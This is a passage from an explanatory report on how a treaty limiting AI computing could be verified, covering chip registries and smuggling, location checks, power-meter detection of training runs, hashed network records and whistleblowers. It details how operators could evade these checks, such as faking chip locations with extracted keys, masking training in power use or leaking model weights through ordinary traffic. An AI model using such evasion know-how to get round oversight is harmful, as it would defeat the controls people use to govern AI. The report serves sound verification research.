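The estimate is also uncertain. Soon after the ownership figures came out in April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated the "other" category by about a million H100-equivalents, as much as the whole proposed limit. The world total comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which covers only five chip designers and begins in 2022 for Nvidia and later for the rest, so the remainder leaves out any chips outside that count.

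A bigger problem is that the limit holds only if the known owners are honest. A company with five million H100-equivalents could keep 100,000 at an undeclared site and be only 2% short at its declared sites. Epoch AI's estimate of Google's TPUs alone ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, so outsiders couldn't notice a gap that small. The company's internal records might reveal it, but a government taking part in the deception could keep inspectors from seeing them.

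Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't show a verifier where they are. Epoch AI says chip locations are outside the scope of its ownership project, and American companies often build data centres abroad. Even Epoch AI's satellite census gives no public location for more than half of world capacity.

The owner of a chip may not be its user either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than four million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of theirs. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates of who uses the chips, with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

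All these ownership figures are nearly a year old. World capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate it would have reached about 60 million H100-equivalents by early December 2026. If the share held by "other" owners stayed the same, they would now hold about ten million.

### Chips that went missing

US export controls offer some evidence of how well sales records work when buyers want to evade them. The United States restricts sales of the best AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. The central estimate is 660,000, which is about a third of China's total computing capacity and enough for 66 sites with 10,000 each.

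The low end of that range comes from specific cases in indictments and news reports, and the rest allows for undetected smuggling. An earlier study by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, gave an equally uncertain estimate that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the AI training capacity China acquired in 2024.

Most of the smuggled chips seem to have passed through server makers or smaller Asian cloud companies after Nvidia sold them. In 2026 US prosecutors accused several employees of Super Micro, an American server maker, of sending at least $500 million, and possibly as much as $2.5 billion, of Nvidia servers to China. A separate allegation concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres reportedly held tens of thousands fewer chips than it had ordered. In both cases Nvidia could have accurately recorded its first customer and still not known where the chips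 went.

Customs records can help track chips after sales records end. A September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $31,000 per H100, the $3.2 billion gap is equivalent to roughly 100,000 chips. The mismatch is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, and it doesn't reveal where the servers are. It was visible only because the two countries kept separate records, so it would not appear if both governments were hiding the trade.

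Serial numbers alone are not enough. In 2025 the policy analyst Gregory Allen told a US House committee that smugglers had put copied serial numbers on other servers before an inspection. An inspector who only compared labels with a list would have found nothing wrong. Inspectors would need to examine the hardware itself and arrive with little warning.

Under the present system, hundreds of thousands of chips can disappear through smuggling. Nobody has been tracking these chips after their first sale, so the smuggling doesn't show that a full registry would fail. But an agreement that began today would have to find the missing chips, and the Chinese government might have little interest in helping.

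### Checking locations from a distance

A chip could report its own location between inspections. Servers at known places send it a message and time the reply, which the chip signs with a secret digital key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, whatever sent it must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Replies to several servers narrow down the area.

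This method can only narrow a chip's location to a region. It could show that a chip registered in Texas had moved to Asia, but probably not that it had moved from a declared building to an off-grid site in the next county. The method works regardless of how the chip gets its power, but it needs a network connection. If a chip stopped responding, inspectors would have a reason to visit its registered site, but no indication of where the chip had gone.

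MIRI's *Summary* of the research, published in March 2026, identifies the secret key as the weak point. A well-equipped attacker could extract the key from a chip and use it to fake the chip's location. Current chips are not secure enough to prevent this.

Scher and colleagues add that current chips lack the necessary software, and owners could refuse to install it. They think chips secure enough for a cautious but hostile state would take two to five more years to develop. Retrofitting chips that governments were already tracking might take one or two years. For now, Scher and colleagues would rely on inspectors who can visit the chips in person.

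The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a location-checking mechanism before companies could export them. Such a law would be most useful against smugglers. It wouldn't cover chips that never leave the United States or chips made in China.

### Old chips, gaming cards and Chinese factories

Chips sold before a registry began are the hardest to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if all new chips went to monitored sites, governments would have to search for hidden ones only once. The hidden chips would also wear out, and their owners couldn't legally replace them. But Scher and colleagues say AI chips typically last a few years, which is long enough for a two-year training run.

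Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on how many exist, not on their share of the total. They therefore disagree with people who say old chips won't matter because new ones will soon heavily outnumber them. Waiting also makes the search harder, because at the present growth rate the stock of chips that governments would have to find more than triples each year.

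Consumer chips are a different kind of gap, because a registry built around specialised memory and packaging would miss most of them. The draft treaty counts any hardware that people can adapt for AI, so a warehouse full of gaming cards could exceed the 16-chip limit. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis. MIRI replies that most processors outside data centres are not yet powerful enough to need monitoring. That is a reason to start with AI chips, but this may change if training methods improve.

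A state with its own chip factories poses a more immediate problem. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, measured by the chips' rated speed. Of the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Chinese customers had legally acquired by the end of 2025, Epoch AI attributes about 400,000 to Nvidia. Most of the other 700,000 or so presumably came from Huawei. To equip a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, the Chinese government would need to divert less than 2% of those 700,000.

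McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. That matters for the overall balance of computing power, but a hidden site needs only a small part of a country's output. Koopmanschap and Barten argue more convincingly that nobody can currently build a secret factory for advanced AI chips because it would be too large and complex. Even if smaller factories became possible, they would be easier to find than the data centres they supplied.

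Their reply doesn't address a known factory that under-reports its output. The draft treaty would put monitors in such factories and stop production wherever the monitors couldn't work. The monitors could compare the number of processors with the memory and packaging the factory used, some of which might come from companies abroad. If China made every part itself and excluded foreign monitors, another government could trust its production records no more than its electricity records.

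### When less computing is enough

A registry also has to keep up with better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. To keep the same protection, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five after one year and below a single H100 within three. Eventually consumer computers might be enough to reach that level, and Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could or should monitor them.

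They would respond by banning research that makes training much more efficient, including research on distributed training outside monitored sites. The treaty's technical body could also lower the limit, perhaps to eight chips at first. If training efficiency improved by 50% a year, the slower rate Rahman assumes under a strict treaty, the limit would take almost seven years to fall from 16 chips to one. The ban would be harder to verify than the registry, because researchers can work on better methods without many chips.

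Koopmanschap and Barten think chip tracking would lose less of its effectiveness than searches for hidden sites if the limit fell, because a registry tracks each chip individually. A lower limit would cost more to enforce but wouldn't make registered chips harder to track. However, it would make unregistered chips more dangerous, since a group too small to matter when the treaty began could later be large enough to violate it.

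## Inspectors, on-site instruments and whistleblowers

Most of the methods described so far work from outside a site, through bills, permits, satellite images or sales records. Once inspectors can enter, they can put their own meter on the cables that feed the chips, and it will record the same load whoever supplies the power.

Baker and colleagues suggest putting meters on the units that distribute power to the servers. A site with 10,000 H100s would need about 1,250 meters, one for each standard eight-chip server, or fewer if inspectors measured whole racks and accepted larger errors. These meters would measure the computers' power separately from the cooling, which a utility's single reading can't do. At a site with its own generators, they would record all the power the computers draw, not just the net flow that the utility measures.

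### Finding every cable

A meter measures only the power flowing through the cable it is on. Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors may need to check for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. Private power can make these checks harder. A site on the grid usually has one main supply to trace, but at xAI's Southaven plant, inspectors would have had to trace the output of 69 turbines.

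Inspectors could check a data centre's rooms and cables most easily during construction, before walls and floors cover them. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks the design of nuclear facilities in the same way, partly by visiting while they are being built, to make sure they contain no hidden rooms or pipes. Many of the announced privately powered campuses are unfinished, so an agreement made soon could still cover their construction.

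Inspectors could also meter the generators and compare their output with the power used within the site. A gap would suggest a cable they had missed. At a 16 MW site, a 5% error in this comparison would be 0.8 MW, enough to run and cool 500 H100s, so the comparison could reveal a second data hall but not a few extra racks.

Cameras can monitor a site between inspectors' visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses cameras that show signs of tampering if anyone opens or alters them. In a data centre, they could record someone moving chips, opening a meter or laying a new cable.

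*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes two precedents for on-site inspections. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, an arrangement that might suit the largest AI campuses. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to request a short-notice inspection of any facility in any member state, and the host can't refuse. This would suit sites that inspectors only suspect. The convention is the more relevant precedent for rival states, since the US commission inspects plants on its own country's territory, but no country has ever used the convention's right to short-notice inspections.

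Baker and colleagues consider design checks, cameras and inspections supplements, because a determined operator could get around any one of them. At a known site, they are mainly useful for protecting the meters.

### Recognising training from power use

A power reading shows that chips are busy but doesn't directly show what they are doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether training could be detected with a meter outside the operator's control. During training, chips pause about once a second to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in a regular pattern. Power use also fluctuates at a site that answers users' requests, but without that pattern.

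The researchers had no measurements from a real site, so they simulated the power use of a data centre in five-minute stretches. One large job took 90% of the peak power, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. They produced 200 stretches in which the large job was training and 200 in which it was answering requests.

The beat of a real training run drifts as hardware slows down or warms up. To follow it, the researchers borrowed a method that sonar operators and astronomers use to track a wandering tone. It divides the readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency. It then looks for the path from frame to frame with the highest score:

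*V* = (sum of *L* − sum of *m*) ÷ *N*

*L* is the strength of the fluctuation at the chosen frequency relative to the typical strength in that frame, on a logarithmic scale. *m* is the number of steps the chosen frequency moves from one frame to the next, and *N* is the number of frames. A slowly drifting beat scores much higher than random fluctuations, because the path loses points for each jump it makes to follow them.

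The researchers set the alarm at a score that only 1% of stretches exceeded when the large job wasn't training. The detector then caught at least 96% of the training stretches, even when the beat drifted widely. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift.

With a 1% false alarm rate for each five-minute stretch, an innocent site would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such stretches. Combining a whole day's readings produced only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated innocent days. An operator who tried to hide training escaped detection in up to 13% of day-long simulated runs, but in a small experiment, hiding it meant using 93% more computing to train an equally good model.

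The meter can be fairly simple. It needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, and sit between the chips and any equipment that smooths the site's demand. Ordinary utility meters are far too slow to show the beat, so a verifier would need its own meter even at a site that bought all its power from the grid. Leaving the grid would therefore not help an operator evade this method.

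The main weakness is the lack of real data. The simulated training follows published measurements, but the researchers built the model of how chips answer requests themselves and haven't compared it with real power readings. Other work, such as processing a large batch of documents, can also make power use rise and fall regularly, and so can the chips' own power controls. An alarm would therefore show only that something at the site was repeating about once a second, and inspectors would have to find out what.

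### Tests on a real chip

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into only one chip, an Nvidia H200. Kimpson gave a detector examples of permitted work only, so that it would flag anything else. The detector caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test, which lasted from five seconds to four minutes each, with a typical delay of three seconds.

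The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The chip was active for only about half an hour of that time, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms at a busy site. If each chip raised false alarms at even that rate, 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,100 an hour. Inspectors would therefore need a way to combine the readings, perhaps by looking for alarms on many chips at once.

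This method also depends on a complete, untampered recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the alarm stayed on almost constantly while the chip was idle, so a verifier would notice the mistake. But if an operator corrupted the recording, the detector could miss hidden training without any sign of failure. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording, spread it over several sessions, and later run known training to check that the detector still works. Even with these checks, an alarm is only a reason to investigate, like an anomaly in a nuclear inspection.

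Power readings are much less useful for measuring the amount of hidden computing. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated how much hidden work a power meter might fail to rule out on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, this was 1.16 times the work the chip could do at full capacity in its declared number format, so the meter put almost no limit on hidden work. In their trials, they hid 0.41 times that capacity.

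The limit fell to 0.059 when the verifier could also rerun the declared work under known conditions and make assumptions about what the hidden work was. Some of the necessary access isn't available yet. For example, outsiders have no deployable way to confirm a chip's clock speed. A verifier could therefore use power readings to decide which sites to investigate, but not to prove that an operator stayed within a computing limit.

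### Recording data traffic

Network traffic gives inspectors a second source of evidence. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that records everything entering and leaving a data centre without showing the contents to the verifier. It would work like this:

1. Equipment on every data cable to the outside calculates a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.
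2. The verifier receives the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility.
4. Computers there rerun the work and check that it produces the same output.

If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Optical splitters give each side a copy of the signals, so each can check the other's equipment without having to trust the other's processors.

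Power readings can indicate that a site is training a model, but not which model or data it is using. The hashes commit the operator to a particular set of inputs and outputs, so it can't invent a different account later. They also make it harder to take a secretly trained model out of the building, although they don't stop anyone from training it.

The design still has a large leak. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could hide about 40 megabits of data a second in its ordinary output, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. They propose several ways to reduce the leak but haven't yet built or tested the device. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

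Recording the traffic between servers would reveal more about the computing, but there is far more of it. Baker and colleagues calculate that a single recording point could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so the equipment would have to keep random samples or analyse the data as it arrived. Recording the links between individual chips would also require new hardware.

### Which checks need the grid

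Baker and colleagues divide the accounting into three questions about how operators use their chips, apart from whether the declared work follows the rules. The last column of the table adds what a utility could contribute to answering each.

| Question | Ways to answer it without a utility | What utility data could add |
|---|---|---|
| Did the operator do the declared work as described? | Rerunning samples, network recordings, records signed by the chips | Almost nothing |
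| Is a known site also doing undeclared work? | The verifier's own power meters, network recordings, records signed by the chips | A rough check on total demand |
| Are there hidden sites? | Chip tracking, whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence, satellites | A list of customers to investigate |

They propose six largely independent "layers" for verifying an agreement. Three rely on technology: security features inside the chips, network recording, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer includes a way to answer all three questions. The sensor layer, for instance, has to include chip tracking, because meters can't reveal buildings that inspectors don't know about.

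Answering the second question takes some arithmetic. Inspectors use meters to measure how many hours the chips were active, then work out how many hours the declared work should have taken:

Chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × share of peak achieved)

The share of peak speed that chips reach is hard to estimate because it ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work and the hardware. Suppose inspectors assume that a company reached 50% when it reached 35%. Its honest declaration would account for only 70% of its chip-hours, and the other 30% would look like hidden work. If inspectors assumed a lower share to avoid accusing honest companies, a cheating company that used its chips efficiently could hide more work.

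None of the six layers requires a utility's cooperation. But an operator only has to prevent one of the three questions from being answered correctly, and will probably choose the one with the weakest checks. Good instruments at known sites would therefore make a hidden site more attractive, particularly one off the grid. A chip registry may show that chips are missing but not where they went, so inspectors would have to rely on people who know about the site.

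### People who know about a hidden site

Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research and ranks whistleblowers first among those for finding secret projects. The ranking is an informal judgement of costs and benefits, but it makes sense because AI projects involve many people who could report them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out people who built and maintained the data centres.

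Private power adds potential witnesses. Electricians and mechanics must install and repair the generators, and a site running on diesel needs regular tanker deliveries. Some of these people would work for outside suppliers, so the operator would have less control over what they said. However, a tanker driver might know about the generators without knowing that the site was undeclared. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees privately compare an operator's declarations with what they know, which would help here.

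Rewards can encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests also offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. But rewards could attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues propose paying only when other evidence confirms the report.

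The financial programme shows that rewards can bring in useful reports under a government that wants them. A secret state project is a much harder case because the state could choose a small, loyal group, watch them closely and tell each person only what they needed to know. The group could also shrink as AI systems take over more of the research.

Baker and colleagues propose a way to protect whistleblowers from that kind of surveillance. An operator would regularly send all its relevant employees to an office secured by the verifier, and everyone would stay for the same length of time so that nobody could tell who had reported something. This could work well at a known company. But a state wouldn't send the staff of a site whose existence it denied, so a report about that site would have to come from colleagues, suppliers or former employees who were included in the visits.

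People who profit from a hidden site have a reason to stay silent, like the power plant owner who covered for the Chinese Bitcoin miner Ben. A reward for reporting the site would have to outweigh that profit.

Interviews could expose staff who are hiding something, if their accounts contradict one another or the operator's declaration. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff. Lie detectors wouldn't add much, because scientists haven't established that polygraph tests are reliable for screening, although the CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take them. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

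Neither Scher nor Baker and colleagues gives an example of a whistleblower exposing a secret AI site. They can't say how often it would happen, and Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of both whistleblowing and interviews unclear. These methods are still worth starting early because they need little new technology and could work for a site of any size, whatever its power source.

### Secrecy and refused access

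AI companies have good reason to keep inspectors away from their computers. A trained model is a set of numbers that a thief can copy, and an inspector's instrument could contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on simple designs for the instruments and examine random samples of them. Inspectors would read the meters on site, under the owner's supervision, instead of sending the data elsewhere. If they had to test a model, a secure computer could limit what they received to a small amount of information, such as whether the model had passed.

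Governments have accepted intrusive arrangements before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and host countries have long escorted nuclear inspectors. An AI data centre may be more sensitive in one respect, because the same building could handle military work, commercial secrets and private users' data.

Domestic regulators can get a court order if an operator refuses to let them in. For inspections between countries, Scher suggests a search warrant from an international judge approved by the host government. That might stop foreign inspectors from abusing their powers, but they would still need the host government to let them in.

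Baker and colleagues say an agreement could treat refusal as a breach in itself, and inspectors could presume that the country was hiding a larger breach, as in nuclear non-proliferation. They recommend a gradual response because a country might also refuse to protect a legitimate military secret. Other members could first ask for an explanation, then request a focused investigation, and later demand that the country temporarily shut down its computers or face partial penalties. None of these steps would reveal what was inside the building, so members would have to rely on satellites and intelligence. They would have less outside evidence to examine if the site were off-grid.

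The choice of inspectors also affects whether a country will admit them. A neutral agency might seem less likely to steal secrets, but it would lack the intelligence services of a major power. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national governments. An AI agency would probably need similar tips to know which off-grid buildings to ask about.

Rival governments would also have to trust the same instruments, and the field was still very small when about 40 people met in Berkeley to plan such systems. Cankaya's report on the workshop, *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, says that demonstrations were at an early stage of development and that China had almost no researchers working on treaty verification for AI. Beijing would have little reason to allow the devices into its data centres without Chinese engineers who can examine them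 and try to break them.
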